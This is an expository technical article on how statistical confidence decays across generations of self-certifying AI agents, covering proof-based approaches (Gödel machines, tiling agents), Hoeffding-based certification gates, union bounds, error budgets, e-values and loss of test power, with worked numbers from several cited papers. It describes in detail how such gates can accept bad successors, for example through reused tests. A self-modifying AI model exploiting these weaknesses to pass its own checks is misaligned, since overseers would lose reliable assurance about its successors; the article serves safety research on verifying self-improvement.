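# Decay of statistical confidence across generations of self-certifying agents

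## What a chain of self-certifying agents is and what each certificate claims

A self-certifying agent makes its own successor and vouches for it. It may build a separate system, retrain a copy of itself or rewrite its own code, and in each case the successor replaces it. Before the handover, the agent tests its successor and, if the results are good enough, issues a certificate stating that the successor still has some property that mattered in the original. The successor then does the same for the next agent. Each agent in the chain is a generation. Generation 0 is the original, often the only one that people built and examined themselves, and a generation's parent is the one immediately before it.

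The property could be competence at a job or a restraint, such as a rule for choosing actions that limits how hard the agent optimizes. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random among the better actions instead of taking the best one. The evidence for either property is a finite sample of test results, so a certificate can be wrong, and it usually allows for some small loss as well. A single certificate may be good, but over a thousand generations the chances of error and the small losses add up, until a long run of passes is weak evidence about how the latest generation compares with generation 0. An obvious remedy is to test every generation against the original, in addition to its parent or instead of it. Whether that works depends on exactly what each certificate claims.

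### From proofs to tests

The strictest version of the idea relies on proof, with no sampling. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts, a problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and the utility function it must maximize. It generates pairs of a candidate rewrite and a proof until it finds a proof that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. Only then does it run the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone would mean continuing the search, so the proof already accounts for better rewrites that might turn up later.

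However, the machine must pass over every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Schmidhuber traced part of this limitation to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A real machine also has limited time and memory to search for proofs.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky, 2013) argues for requiring proof because small risks accumulate over many self-modifications. The post announced a draft paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff on "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of successors much like themselves, goals included, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. If each self-modification carries an independent chance of catastrophe, the total chance approaches certainty as modifications accumulate. At a risk of one in a million per step, the chance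 of avoiding catastrophe over a billion steps is (1 − 10⁻⁶) to the power 10⁹, or about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Yudkowsky concluded that average scores on a set of test problems are the wrong kind of evidence for changes that could cause catastrophic failure, such as changes to the code that represents the agent's goals. A proof is as strong as its axioms, and if the axioms are true, even the thousandth proof adds no new risk.

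The argument is correct if the chance per step is constant, but it does not apply if the chance shrinks quickly enough from step to step to keep the total small. Statistical schemes use a shrinking chance of this kind.

Proofs also had their own problems. LessWrong's reference page *Tiling Agents* frames the problem as one of trust, namely how the original agent can know that later generations keep goals like its own. In a purely logical setting, the natural answer is to prove that whatever the successor proves is true, but Löb's theorem rules this out. A formal system can prove "if this system proves P, then P" only for statements P that it already proves, so a consistent agent cannot establish the general reliability of a successor that reasons from the same axioms. The naive fix gives each generation a weaker system than its parent had. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways round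 the obstacle but left the case of probabilistic agents open. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, have since sketched tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, taking up Stuart Armstrong's remark that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason in probabilities. Such results give conditions under which a property persists, but someone still has to check whether a particular trained system meets them.

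Finding out whether a change improves a learning system requires sampling. A neural network has millions of weights or more, adjusted to fit data by a partly random procedure, and nobody can write down axioms that would prove a retrained image classifier will be right more often on photographs. For this reason, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM* (Statistical Gödel Machine), kept Schmidhuber's outer loop but replaced the proof with a statistical test. In their design, a proposer suggests a change, a harness runs the current and changed systems side by side, and a gate, the rule for accepting successors, accepts or rejects the change based on the test results.

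The usual alternative is to adopt whatever scored better in a few trials. Wu and colleagues compared this with the gate in 2,000 simulated chains of changes, on a small benchmark where they knew the true utility of every configuration. The quick screening let through at least one change that wasn't an improvement in 76.5% of the chains. The gate let none through but needed about nine times as many paired evaluations. In another setting of the same benchmark, the quick screening made no errors either, so the gate's extra evaluations gave no benefit.

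### The certificate

The comparison uses a fixed distribution of tasks and a scoring rule that gives each attempt a score between 0 and 1. The successor is compared with a reference agent, which may be the parent, the original, or every ancestor in turn. Both agents attempt the same task, and the successor's score minus the reference's gives a difference between −1 and 1. The true average of this difference over the whole distribution is μ, so a negative μ means the successor is worse than the reference.

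A certificate with tolerance ε and failure probability δ is the statement

μ ≥ −ε,

backed by a test that passes a successor with μ < −ε with probability at most δ. In words, the successor is no worse than the named reference by more than ε, and a successor that is worse than that gets through at most a fraction δ of the time. The reference belongs to the statement. "No worse by more than 0.02" is a different assurance when the comparison is with the parent than when it is with generation 0.

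To run the test, the agent first settles on the successor and then draws n fresh tasks independently. The order matters, because the test has to keep its stated failure probability given everything that happened before it, a requirement that goes by the name of conditional validity. Let D be the average difference on the n tasks. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes nothing about the scores beyond independence and their range, gives

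P(D − μ ≥ w) ≤ exp(−nw²/2).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for w gives a half-width of w = √(2 ln(1/δ)/n). The gate passes the successor when D − w ≥ −ε. If μ is below −ε, the successor can pass only when D exceeds μ by more than w. By the inequality, the probability of this is at most δ, as promised.

The simplest choice is to make the half-width equal to the tolerance. The gate then passes any successor that scores at least as well as the reference on the sample, and the number of paired tests is

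n = 2 ln(1/δ)/ε².

For a half-width of 0.02 and δ = 0.01, that is 2 × 4.605 / 0.0004, or about 23,000 paired tests.

Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of tests. The number grows only logarithmically as the failure probability δ shrinks, so cutting δ from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ multiplies it by fifty, to about 1.15 million. This partly answers the 2013 argument, since tiny failure probabilities are achievable with a feasible number of tests when the claim is about an average. But the calculation assumes that the test tasks come from the same distribution as the tasks the successor will meet. If there is a 1% chance that they do not, a δ of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ greatly understates the chance that the certificate is wrong.

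A bound on average loss also doesn't rule out rare disasters. A successor that matches its reference everywhere except on one task in a thousand, where it fails completely, loses at most 0.001 on average, well within a tolerance of 0.02. Wu and colleagues concede that their own guarantee doesn't bound catastrophic tail losses either. An agent could score the disaster directly, with one point for every task without it. But showing at δ = 0.01 that the disaster happens less than once in a million tasks would take about 4.6 million tests without a single occurrence. Yudkowsky's objection therefore still largely applies to failures of this sort.

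### Failure probability, tolerance and measurement error

Failure probability, tolerance and measurement error are easy to confuse. The failure probability δ limits how often the test would pass a successor that lacks the certified property. The tolerance ε is a real loss that the certificate permits, and a perfect test with unlimited data would permit it too. Measurement error is the gap between a successor's score on the sampled tests and its true expected score; in a paired test, it is the gap between D and μ. With ε and δ held fixed, measurement error shrinks as the sample grows.

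A certificate can be true even when the successor is worse than its reference. Suppose a successor is truly 0.015 worse but scores 0.004 better on the sample, a measurement error of 0.019. If the tolerance and half-width are both 0.02, the gate passes it. The certificate is true because the loss of 0.015 is within the tolerance, so no failure in the sense of δ has occurred.

A training run by Wu and colleagues shows how much depends on which statement the gate checks. They trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and then tried to improve it over two rounds. In each round they trained three versions of the current network at different learning rates, chose the best on a set of development images, and compared it with its parent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool. In the first round, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the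 parent was right on 954, a gain of 11.9 percentage points, and the gate accepted the candidate. The second candidate scored 0.43 points better on the development images, but on the fresh draws only it was right on 401 and only its parent was right on 405, and the gate rejected it.

That gate required evidence of improvement. On the same data, the candidate would have passed a gate that only required ruling out a loss of more than 0.02. The failure probability in the second round was 0.0083, which gives a Hoeffding half-width of 0.0196 at 25,000 pairs. The observed difference was −0.0002, so the lower bound is about −0.0197, just above the −0.02 limit. The refusal was not evidence of harm either, as Wu and colleagues point out. On 12,804 further images, the rejected network scored 0.04 points above its parent.

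The same run suggests that 23,000 is higher than necessary. The second candidate and its parent disagreed on only 806 of the 25,000 draws, so nearly all the differences were zero, and a normal approximation gives a half-width near 0.003 instead of 0.02. Hoeffding's inequality does not account for this because it allows for the worst possible spread of scores. Wu and colleagues used an exact binomial test on the disagreements, which does account for it. When successors differ little from their references, such tests provide the same assurance with far fewer samples.

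Small samples are a more serious problem. At 30 pairs and δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's half-width for differences between −1 and 1 is 0.39, which is too wide to detect a gain of a few percentage points. The pairs must also be properly matched, because no choice of δ guards against comparing a successor with the wrong baseline. Wu and colleagues first reported a gain of 5.51 points on CIFAR-100, another image benchmark, from 30 training runs. Their revised account gives 1.54 points for the matched pairs and explains that the larger number rested on a different baseline.

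### What a pass is worth

A δ of 5% means that a bad successor passes with probability at most 5%. The probability that a successor is bad given that it passed is often higher than 5%.

Getting from one to the other takes two more numbers. One is the share of candidates that are bad before any testing, π. The other is the test's power, the probability that it passes a good candidate. Bayes' rule then gives

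P(bad, given a pass) = πδ / (πδ + (1 − π) × power),

if bad candidates pass at exactly the rate δ. Those far below the tolerance will pass less often, so this is the unfavourable case.

Suppose a test has a failure probability of 5% and a power of 0.8, and an agent uses it on 1,000 candidates, a fifth of which are bad. About 10 of the 200 bad candidates and 640 of the 800 good ones pass, so roughly 1.5% of those that pass are bad. If 95% of the candidates are bad instead, 47 or 48 of the 950 bad ones and 40 of the 50 good ones pass. About 54% of the successors that pass are then bad, although the test is the same.

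A power of 0.8 also requires many samples. Under the simple gate above, where half-width and tolerance are equal, a successor exactly as good as its reference passes only about half the time, because its sample score is about as likely to fall below the reference's as above it. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, guaranteeing it an 80% chance of passing by Hoeffding's inequality takes about 58,000 pairs. Wu and colleagues calculated that, in one of their simulated settings, their test would detect a true gain of 0.10 only 28.7% of the time at the 5% level with at most 512 samples. If 95% of candidates are bad, lowering the power from 0.8 to 0.287 raises the share of bad successors among those that pass from 54% to 77%.

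The share of bad candidates depends on whatever proposes them, and it can change along a chain. A crude early system has many easy improvements available, while most changes to a well-tuned one probably do nothing or do harm. The classifier fits this pattern, gaining 12 points in the first round and nothing measurable in the second, though two rounds are weak evidence of a trend. Since an agent seldom knows the share of bad candidates, guarantees for whole chains use only δ. They add up the failure probabilities of all the tests to bound the chance that any bad successor is accepted (the union bound). This bound holds whatever the proposer does, but it describes the procedure before the tests begin. Even if an agent keeps to 5% on every test, most of the successors it accepts can still be bad.

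## How failure probabilities add up over generations

Suppose a chain issues n certificates. Let Bₖ be the event that certificate k is false, meaning that the gate passes a successor whose true loss exceeds the tolerance. If each of these events has probability at most δ, then

P(at least one false certificate) ≤ P(B₁) + P(B₂) + … + P(Bₙ) ≤ nδ.

The first inequality is the union bound. Let N be the number of false certificates in the chain. Its expected value is P(B₁) + … + P(Bₙ), since each event adds its probability to the total. N is at least 1 whenever any certificate is false, so the probability of at least one false certificate is at most the expected number. The bound holds even if a false certificate at one generation makes another more or less likely, because the argument never multiplies probabilities.

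The hard part is showing that P(Bₖ) ≤ δ for each k, because the successors aren't known in advance. The successor that faces test 40 depends on the results of the first 39. A test that passes any bad successor chosen beforehand at most 1% of the time may pass bad ones far more often once the proposer has learned from earlier results on the same tasks. Conditional validity rules this out by requiring the limit of δ to hold after every possible history, and averaging over histories then gives P(Bₖ) ≤ δ. Using fresh tasks for each successor is enough to ensure conditional validity, even if the steps are not independent.

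A single step can also have several sources of error. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) analyses agents that revise their own harness, the software around a language model. It calculates the failure probability of one step by adding the chances that each of several estimates misses its true value. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026), on AI-proposed changes to formal specifications, adds failure chances in the same way for two groups of test outcomes that may overlap, because the groups may not be independent. So if a gate relies on five measurements that each fail at most 0.2% of the time, its δ is 1%, and that 1% is added to the sum over generations.

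### The first false certificate

Conditional validity at every step is a demanding assumption for a chain that tests itself, because a bad generation may also be a bad tester, and one false certificate could then make every later one worthless. The sum of the generations' failure probabilities is still an upper bound on the chance that anything goes wrong, because that chance depends only on the first failure.

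Let Fₖ be the event that certificate k is false and all earlier ones are true. A chain with any false certificates has exactly one first false certificate, so the events Fₖ cannot overlap, and their probabilities add up exactly:

P(at least one false certificate) = P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(Fₙ).

Each term P(Fₖ) is the probability that the first k − 1 certificates are true, multiplied by the probability that certificate k is false given that they are. The first factor is at most 1, and the second is at most δ if the test is valid when all earlier certificates are true, so P(Fₖ) ≤ δ. The calculation does not include tests that come after a false certificate. The argument assumes that a generation with a true certificate still tests its successor properly.

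If the first false certificate makes all later ones false, the expected number of false certificates rises, but the chance of at least one stays the same. In a chain of 100 generations where each test has a 0.001 probability of failing if no earlier test has failed, that chance is about 9.5%. The expected number is 0.1 if failures do not spread and about 4.9 if they do.

### Sum and product

Splitting by the first failure also gives a sharper bound. For the chain to stay clean, each certificate must be true given that all earlier ones were, and conditional validity makes each of those probabilities at least 1 − δ. Multiplying them gives

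P(at least one false certificate) ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ.

This formula is exact if the tests are independent and each fails with probability exactly δ. It still holds as an upper bound if the tests are only conditionally valid, provided δ is fixed in advance. For δ = 0.01, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Certificates | Sum, nδ | Product, 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 50% | 39% |
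| 100 | 100% | 63% |
| 200 | 200% | 87% |

From 100 certificates on, the union bound is at least 100%, so it gives no information. The product formula gives a failure probability that stays below 100% but approaches it as the number of certificates grows.

Without conditional validity, the true probability can exceed the product and reach the sum. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, constructs a case with one hidden test task, drawn at random from N tasks and then reused. Candidate j can solve only task j, so every candidate is nearly useless, and each one alone passes with probability 1/N. The agent tries them in order. Each rejection rules out one task, so after j − 1 rejections the next candidate passes with probability 1/(N − j + 1), and one of the N candidates is certain to pass.

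With N = 100, each candidate has a 1% failure probability on its own, and the probability of at least one failure is exactly 100% when the task is reused. The union bound is exact in this case because only one candidate can match the task, so no two failures can occur together. Drawing a new task for each candidate would lower the probability to 63%. Keeping the reused task secret does not help, since each rejection still reveals information about it. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) avoids the need for fresh tests by releasing only the decisions and dividing the allowed error among all possible decision histories.

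When the total is small, the sum and the product are nearly equal, differing by at most (nδ)²/2, which is about an eighth of a percentage point at a total of 5%. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, studied tests that arrive one at a time with no known end, as in a genetics project that keeps adding mouse strains. They gained almost no power by switching from the sum to the product. To hold 100 tests to a total of 5%, each test can have a failure probability of 0.0500% under the sum and 0.0513% under the product.

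### When the bound is far above the truth

Dependence can make the true probability much lower than either bound. Suppose a hundred nearly identical bad successors are tested on the same sample of tasks, and all were chosen before the sample was drawn. If one of them passes by chance, the others pass too, so the chance of any false certificate stays near 1% instead of 63% or 100%. The union bound still holds but is very loose. An agent can seldom use this to claim a lower probability, because it would have to show how strongly the failures overlap.

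Tian and Ramdas identify two other sources of slack. A test may fail less often than its stated δ, and a good candidate cannot produce a false certificate at all, although its test still adds δ to the sum. Lu gives an example of the first, in which a gate based on Hoeffding's inequality, with 16 pairs and δ = 0.05, requires at least 13 wins. If wins and losses are equally likely, a candidate passes with probability 1.06%, about a fifth of δ. Over twenty such tests, the stated failure probabilities add up to 100%, but the actual probability of at least one false pass is about 19%.

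Simulations by Wu and colleagues show both effects. They ran 2,000 chains of 40 rounds in each of four artificial settings, screening candidates on four observations and then testing the promising ones at a failure probability of 5%. For 40 tests, the failure probabilities add up to 200%, and the chance of at least one failure is 87% if the tests are independent. Only 3.35% to 3.95% of the chains accepted anything that wasn't an improvement.

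Nearly all the errors came from candidates that neither helped nor hurt, which made up 30% of proposals. Fewer than a third of these passed screening, so on average about four per chain reached the full test. The error rate implies that each of those had roughly a 1% chance of passing the full test, not 5%. In two of the settings, the chance of a strong proposal depended on how much the chain had already gained, but this dependence between rounds did not raise the error rate.

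These low rates are specific to the simulated proposers. A proposer that offered mostly useless changes, or a test whose true failure rate was close to 5%, would bring the total much closer to the bound. A guarantee that has to hold for any proposer therefore cannot depend on the total staying well below the bound.

### An error budget for an endless chain

With the same δ at every generation, the sum grows without limit. An error budget avoids this by fixing a total δ for the whole chain and giving test k a share δₖ, with shares that shrink fast enough to keep their sum within the total. One simple choice is

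δₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)].

The kth test's share is δ/[k(k + 1)]. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), all but the first and last terms cancel when the first n shares are added, leaving δ(1 − 1/(n + 1)). This total approaches δ as n grows but never exceeds it. At δ = 0.05, the first test gets 0.025, the second about 0.0083 and the hundredth about 0.000005.

Such small shares are practical because the number of paired tests, 2 ln(1/δₖ)/ε², grows only logarithmically as the share δₖ shrinks. Generation 100 needs ln(202,000)/ln(40), or about 3.3, times as many tests as generation 1. The next table compares this schedule with one that halves the share each generation, using a tolerance and half-width of 0.02.

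| Generation | Paired tests with δ/[k(k + 1)] | Paired tests with δ/2ᵏ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,400 | 18,400 |
| 10 | 38,500 | 49,600 |
| 100 | 61,100 | 361,600 |
| 1,000 | 84,100 | 3,480,700 |

Both schedules keep the total failure probability at 5%. Under the first, each tenfold increase in the number of generations adds about 23,000 tests to the latest certificate. Under the schedule that halves the share each generation, the number of tests grows linearly with the generation number k, because the logarithm of 2ᵏ is proportional to k. The shares in a useful schedule therefore have to shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, but not much faster.

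If the length of the chain is known in advance, equal shares require fewer pairs. For 100 generations, each test gets a failure probability of 0.0005 and needs about 38,000 pairs to keep the half-width at 0.02, or 3.8 million in total. The open-ended schedule needs about 5.2 million pairs for the same half-width over the same 100 generations, but it works without fixing the chain's length in advance. If an agent cannot enlarge its samples, the shrinking shares reduce the power of its tests, and it rejects more good successors.

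The index k must count every test, including those that end in rejection. A rejected candidate issues no certificate, but its test still had a chance of passing it wrongly, and the sum must include that chance. If an agent tests twenty candidates for every one it accepts, its hundredth accepted generation comes at about test 2,000 and needs 4.9 times the original sample, compared with 3.3 times if k counted only accepted generations.

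Wu and colleagues therefore reserve each test's share of the error budget before looking at any results. They deduct that share even if the test is interrupted, and they do not let a restart reset the test count to 1. Their image classifier used 0.033 of its 0.05 budget in two tests, even though the gate rejected the second candidate. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) applies the same accounting, in which each edit an agent makes to itself uses up part of a single budget.

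### Theorem 1 of the Statistical Gödel Machine

In the September 2026 revision of their paper, Wu and colleagues put conditional validity and the budget together in a single theorem. Before test k, there is a history Gₖ, which includes all earlier results, the current agent, the chosen candidate and the share δₖ. Let Hₖ be the event that the candidate is not an improvement, so that μₖ ≤ 0, and let Aₖ be the event that the gate accepts it. The theorem has two premises:

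- Whenever Hₖ holds, P(Aₖ | Gₖ) ≤ δₖ.
- The agent sets δₖ before it sees any results of test k, and however the run unfolds, the shares add up to at most δ.

The probability of ever accepting a candidate that is not an improvement is at most δ, regardless of the number of tests. The proof takes four steps.

1. The history fixes both agents, and therefore fixes μₖ, even though nobody knows its value. Whether Hₖ holds is therefore already a fact when the test begins.
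2. If Hₖ does not hold, a false acceptance is impossible. If it does hold, the first premise limits the probability of acceptance to δₖ. In both cases, the probability of a false acceptance at test k, given the history, is at most δₖ.
3. Averaging over histories gives P(Hₖ and Aₖ) ≤ E[δₖ], the expected value of the share.
4. By the union bound, the probability of any false acceptance is at most E[δ₁] + E[δ₂] + …, which equals E[δ₁ + δ₂ + …]. The second premise keeps the sum inside the brackets at or below δ in every run, so its expected value is at most δ too.

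The shares appear as expected values in step 3 because the agent may choose them as it goes. It can give a promising candidate a larger share, as long as it decides before the test and stays within the total. For certificates that allow a tolerance, the definition of Hₖ changes from μₖ ≤ 0 to μₖ < −ε, and every step of the proof still works.

Lu proved a parallel result in October 2026 for a run of at most M tests, including those of rejected candidates, with shares fixed in advance rather than chosen during the run. A failure means accepting a candidate that violates the user's specified improvement criterion. The proof also averages the conditional bounds and adds them up, and Lu extends it to endless runs with the halving schedule.

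Lu also specifies a test that meets the premise. It uses the same Hoeffding half-width as the simple gate described earlier, but raises the required score difference to allow for any mismatch between the test and actual use. Lu checked both the budget result and this test in the proof-checking language Lean. Neither paper presents the probability theory as new. In practice, an agent has to establish that each test meets the premise, and the theorem does not help with that.

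Wu and colleagues derive as a corollary that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no generation is worse than generation 0 if the scoring rule and task distribution stay the same and the agent changes only by accepting candidates. This holds because, with that probability, every accepted change is a true improvement. Testing each candidate against its parent alone is enough in this case, because the gate requires an improvement every time. If the gate instead allows a small loss at each generation, those losses can add up even when every certificate is true.

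When generation 0 is the reference, a fresh test of generation 100 by a reliable tester has only its own failure probability, whether or not the previous 99 certificates were true. Using this reference does not reduce the chance that at least one certificate is false, because each of the hundred tests can still give a wrong pass.

### What a guarantee for each decision leaves open

Some gates limit the failure probability of each decision but not of the whole run. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes one for agents that edit their own prompts. The gate uses only questions that exactly one of the two versions, current or candidate, answers correctly. Each such question counts as a bet. The stake starts at 1, grows by half when the candidate wins and halves when it loses. The gate accepts the candidate once the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the candidate is no better than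 the current version, the stake cannot grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The agent can therefore check the stake after every question and stop early without raising the failure probability above 5%.

ZayxShawn states that this is not a bound for the whole run. Each candidate that is not an improvement can add up to 0.05 to the expected number of false acceptances, so a hundred such candidates can add up to five. Even with conditional validity, meaning that each test's chance of a false acceptance stays at or below 0.05 given all earlier results, the chance of at least one false acceptance among the hundred could be as high as 99.4%. The theory does not establish conditional validity for PACE, because PACE reuses the same small set of questions in every round and its proposals adapt to earlier results. ZayxShawn treats the effect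 of this reuse as a question for experiments.

In experiments on grade-school math problems with no real improvement available, an agent that kept any higher-scoring change accepted an average of 13 to 21 changes per run, and a later check classed 72% to 100% of them as false. PACE did better, accepting fewer than one per run. But three runs for each of three models were too few to detect a failure that happens once in a hundred runs, let alone show what happens over a thousand generations. ZayxShawn chose not to correct for the whole run because a version that did so sometimes missed a real improvement.

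*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) covers the whole run but bounds a different quantity, the expected share of accepted updates whose loss meets or exceeds the tolerance. On two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, the average share of accepted updates that were inferior was 2.78% with the paper's gate, compared with 45.59% with a gate that accepts any higher score.

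A 5% limit on this share allows fifty bad updates among a thousand accepted ones. That may be tolerable for competence at a job, since later improvements can make up for earlier losses. But the limit is a weak assurance for a restraint that no later generation would restore, because a single bad update is enough to lose it permanently.

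## What it costs to keep the total failure probability bounded

An error budget limits a chain's total failure probability by making later tests stricter. Stricter tests reject more bad successors, but also more good ones. An agent that never enlarges its samples eventually rejects most of the real improvements it finds.

### Why later tests reject real improvements

Wu and colleagues calculated the loss for a candidate that is truly better than its parent by 0.10. Each paired observation is a win (+1) with probability 0.55 and a loss (−1) otherwise, and a test can use at most 512 observations. The test is a bet like the one in PACE, with smaller stakes. Its capital starts at 1, grows by a fifth after each win and shrinks by a fifth after each loss. The gate checks the capital after 32, 128 and 512 observations and accepts the candidate if the capital has reached 1/δₖ.

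Without a budget, every test has a failure probability of 0.05, so the capital has to reach 20, which takes 290 wins at the last check. With a total budget of 0.05 and the schedule δ/[k(k + 1)], the tenth test has a failure probability of 0.05/110, or about 0.00045. The capital then has to reach 2,200, which takes 301 wins. The candidate wins about 282 times on average, with a standard deviation of 11, so needing eleven more wins cuts its chance of passing from 28.7% to 4.6%.

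| Failure probability of the test | Power of the betting test | Power of the best possible test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, no budget | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| Budget, test 1 (0.025) | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| Budget, test 2 (0.0083) | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| Budget, test 10 (0.00045) | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Budget, test 40 (0.00003) | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The last column comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test for a given failure probability. Here, that test uses all 512 observations and accepts if the number of wins is high enough. The betting test is clearly less powerful, but by the tenth test even the most powerful one misses 85% of these improvements, and only more data would help at that point.

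Wu and colleagues also give a sample size that is enough for a test based on Hoeffding's inequality. To accept a true gain of μ with probability at least 1 − β, it needs slightly more than

n = (2/μ²)(√ln(1/δₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

pairs. For a gain of 0.10 and an 80% chance of acceptance, that is about 1,800 pairs without a budget, 3,270 at the tenth budgeted test and 5,770 at the thousandth. The budget therefore roughly triples the cost of a test over a thousand tests. The size of the gain matters much more, because it enters as a square: a gain of 0.01 at the thousandth test needs about 577,000 pairs.

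A gate that only rules out losses above a tolerance has the same problem, sometimes abruptly. Suppose an agent tests every generation on 58,000 pairs, with a tolerance of 0.02, a budget of 0.05 and Hoeffding's half-width. Parent and successor are equally good but get different results on a tenth of the tasks. At the first test, the half-width is 0.011 and the successor is almost certain to pass. By the hundredth, the half-width is 0.0205, slightly more than the tolerance, so the successor has to outscore its parent on the sample to pass. Its chance of doing so is about 35%, falling to about 0.1% by the thousandth test.

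*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* compared gates with and without a bound on total failure probability in live runs. In each run, a language model proposed up to eight changes per round, for 200 rounds, to a program that classifies forest cover. Each gate was tested in 30 runs. One gate split a failure budget of 0.05 evenly over the 1,600 possible comparisons in a run. With a test set of 2,000 examples, it accepted 1.3 changes per run and gained 2.35 percentage points, with no false acceptances in the 30 runs. A gate that held each comparison to 0.05, with no total budget, accepted 6.4 changes per run and gained 6.45 points, but made four false acceptances in the 30 runs. With 10,000 examples, the even split gained 6.90 points and the unbudgeted gate gained 7.23, so five times the data closed most of the gap.

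This fits the paper's formula for the smallest gain that such a test reliably detects, about √(2d ln(1/δₖ)/n), where n is the number of examples and d is the share of them on which the two versions differ. If d is 5%, a test under the even split can detect gains of about 2.3 points with 2,000 examples and 1.0 point with 10,000.

How an agent divides its budget also matters. The paper's own gate, REUSE, gained 7.02 points with 2,000 examples and made no false acceptances, although its budget also has to cover every possible history of decisions. It gives each first-round candidate a share of about 0.0016, compared with 0.00003 under the even split. Once it has accepted a candidate, it becomes much stricter than the even split. This probably explains much of the difference, because an unimproved program has the most room for large gains, which are the easiest to detect.

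### Evidence as a bet

The capital in these tests is an e-value, a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis is that the successor is no better than its reference. After each pair with a score difference X between −1 and 1, the test multiplies its capital by 1 + λX, where λ is the fraction staked. If the successor is no better, no choice of stakes makes the expected capital grow, so Ville's inequality applies as it does to PACE, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. A large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis, just as a gambler's long run of profits is evidence that the game isn't fair.

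The stake doesn't affect this limit, but it strongly affects power. With a stake of a fifth and a true gain of 0.10, the logarithm of the capital falls by 0.00014 per observation on average, so the capital tends to drift down slightly even though the candidate is better, and the candidate needs some luck to pass. The best stake for this gain is a tenth. The capital then typically grows by half a percent per observation, reaching 20 after about 600 observations and 2,200 after about 1,540.

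An agent does not know the gain in advance, so it cannot choose the best stake. It can divide its starting capital among several stakes, because an average of e-values is also an e-value, but this does not always help. Wu and colleagues tried six stakes between 1/64 and 1/2, and at the tenth budgeted test the mixture detected a gain of 0.10 only 1.7% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the single stake. The capital on well-chosen stakes did not grow enough within 512 observations to make up for the rest.

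E-values suit self-modifying agents because they let an agent stop a test early, and because methods that combine them across a chain can allow the tests to depend on one another. Gao and colleagues point out that many methods based on p-values assume independence. That assumption is hard to justify when each successor depends on earlier results.

### When acceptances run out

If every test has the same limited number of observations, power keeps falling as the chain goes on. Wu and colleagues proved, as their Proposition 1, that under certain conditions the expected total number of acceptances is finite. This is true even if the chain never ends and every candidate is a real improvement. The conditions are:

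- The shares δₖ add up to at most δ in every run.
- For each test there is a reference distribution of results, such as the results of a worthless candidate, under which the gate accepts with probability at most δₖ.
- No set of results is more than C times as likely for the actual candidate as under the reference distribution, with the same C for all tests.

The third condition limits how much evidence a single test can provide. If all three conditions hold, the gate accepts the actual candidate at test k with probability at most Cδₖ. The expected number of acceptances over all tests is therefore at most Cδ. Because this is finite, the gate accepts only finitely many times with probability 1.

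When each observation is a win or a loss, N observations give C = 2ᴺ. This is because a perfect candidate always wins and a worthless one wins half the time, so each observation is at most twice as likely for the real candidate. With ten observations per test and δ = 0.05, the expected number of acceptances is at most 51. A worthless candidate wins all ten comparisons with probability 1/1,024, which exceeds the share δₖ from the seventh test on. From that test on, a gate that decides from the results alone must reject even a candidate that wins all ten.

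With 512 observations, C is about 10¹⁵⁴, which puts the cutoff near test 2.6 × 10⁷⁶. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound has no practical use at this size. The power table is a better guide because it shows that gains of 0.10 become hard to detect within a few dozen tests.

Proposition 1 does not show that every safe chain must stop. If sample sizes grow with k, no single C covers all tests. With sample sizes from the Hoeffding formula, a gate accepts a gain of 0.10 at least 80% of the time, however late the test comes. Even capping the sample size does not guarantee a finite C, because some kinds of measurement can produce a single result that is almost impossible for a worthless candidate. The total failure probability can also stay bounded when the shares have an infinite sum, because tests that share evidence can fail together. But an agent can't avoid the limit just by declaring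 a new era with a fresh budget, because each new budget adds another δ to the total.

Running out of acceptances may matter little for a chain of improvements. A score between 0 and 1 can rise by 0.10 at most ten times, so an endless series of improvements has to consist of ever smaller ones. The limit is more serious for an agent that has to keep replacing itself, for instance because its hardware or software changes, and only needs each successor to be worse by no more than a set tolerance. Without the limit on acceptances, such a chain could go on indefinitely.

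### Weaker limits that preserve power

An agent that cannot collect larger samples can use a weaker guarantee. The simplest is to limit the error probability of each decision separately, as PACE does. Power then stays constant along the chain, but the number of false acceptances can grow in proportion to the number of tests. *SAGE* (2026), another gate of this type, uses a paired test that gives more weight to tasks the candidate newly fails than to tasks it newly solves.

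A moving window limits errors over any W consecutive tests. Feng and colleagues used this approach for updates to medical software. In its simplest form, every test has a failure probability of δ/W, which never shrinks. The table compares these limits at 5%, with a window of 100 tests.

| What the gate limits to 5% | Failure probability of test 1,000 | Upper limit on expected false acceptances in 1,000 tests |
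|---|---|---|
| Total over the whole chain | 0.00000005 | 0.05 |
| Total over any 100 consecutive tests | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| Each test | 0.05 | 50 |

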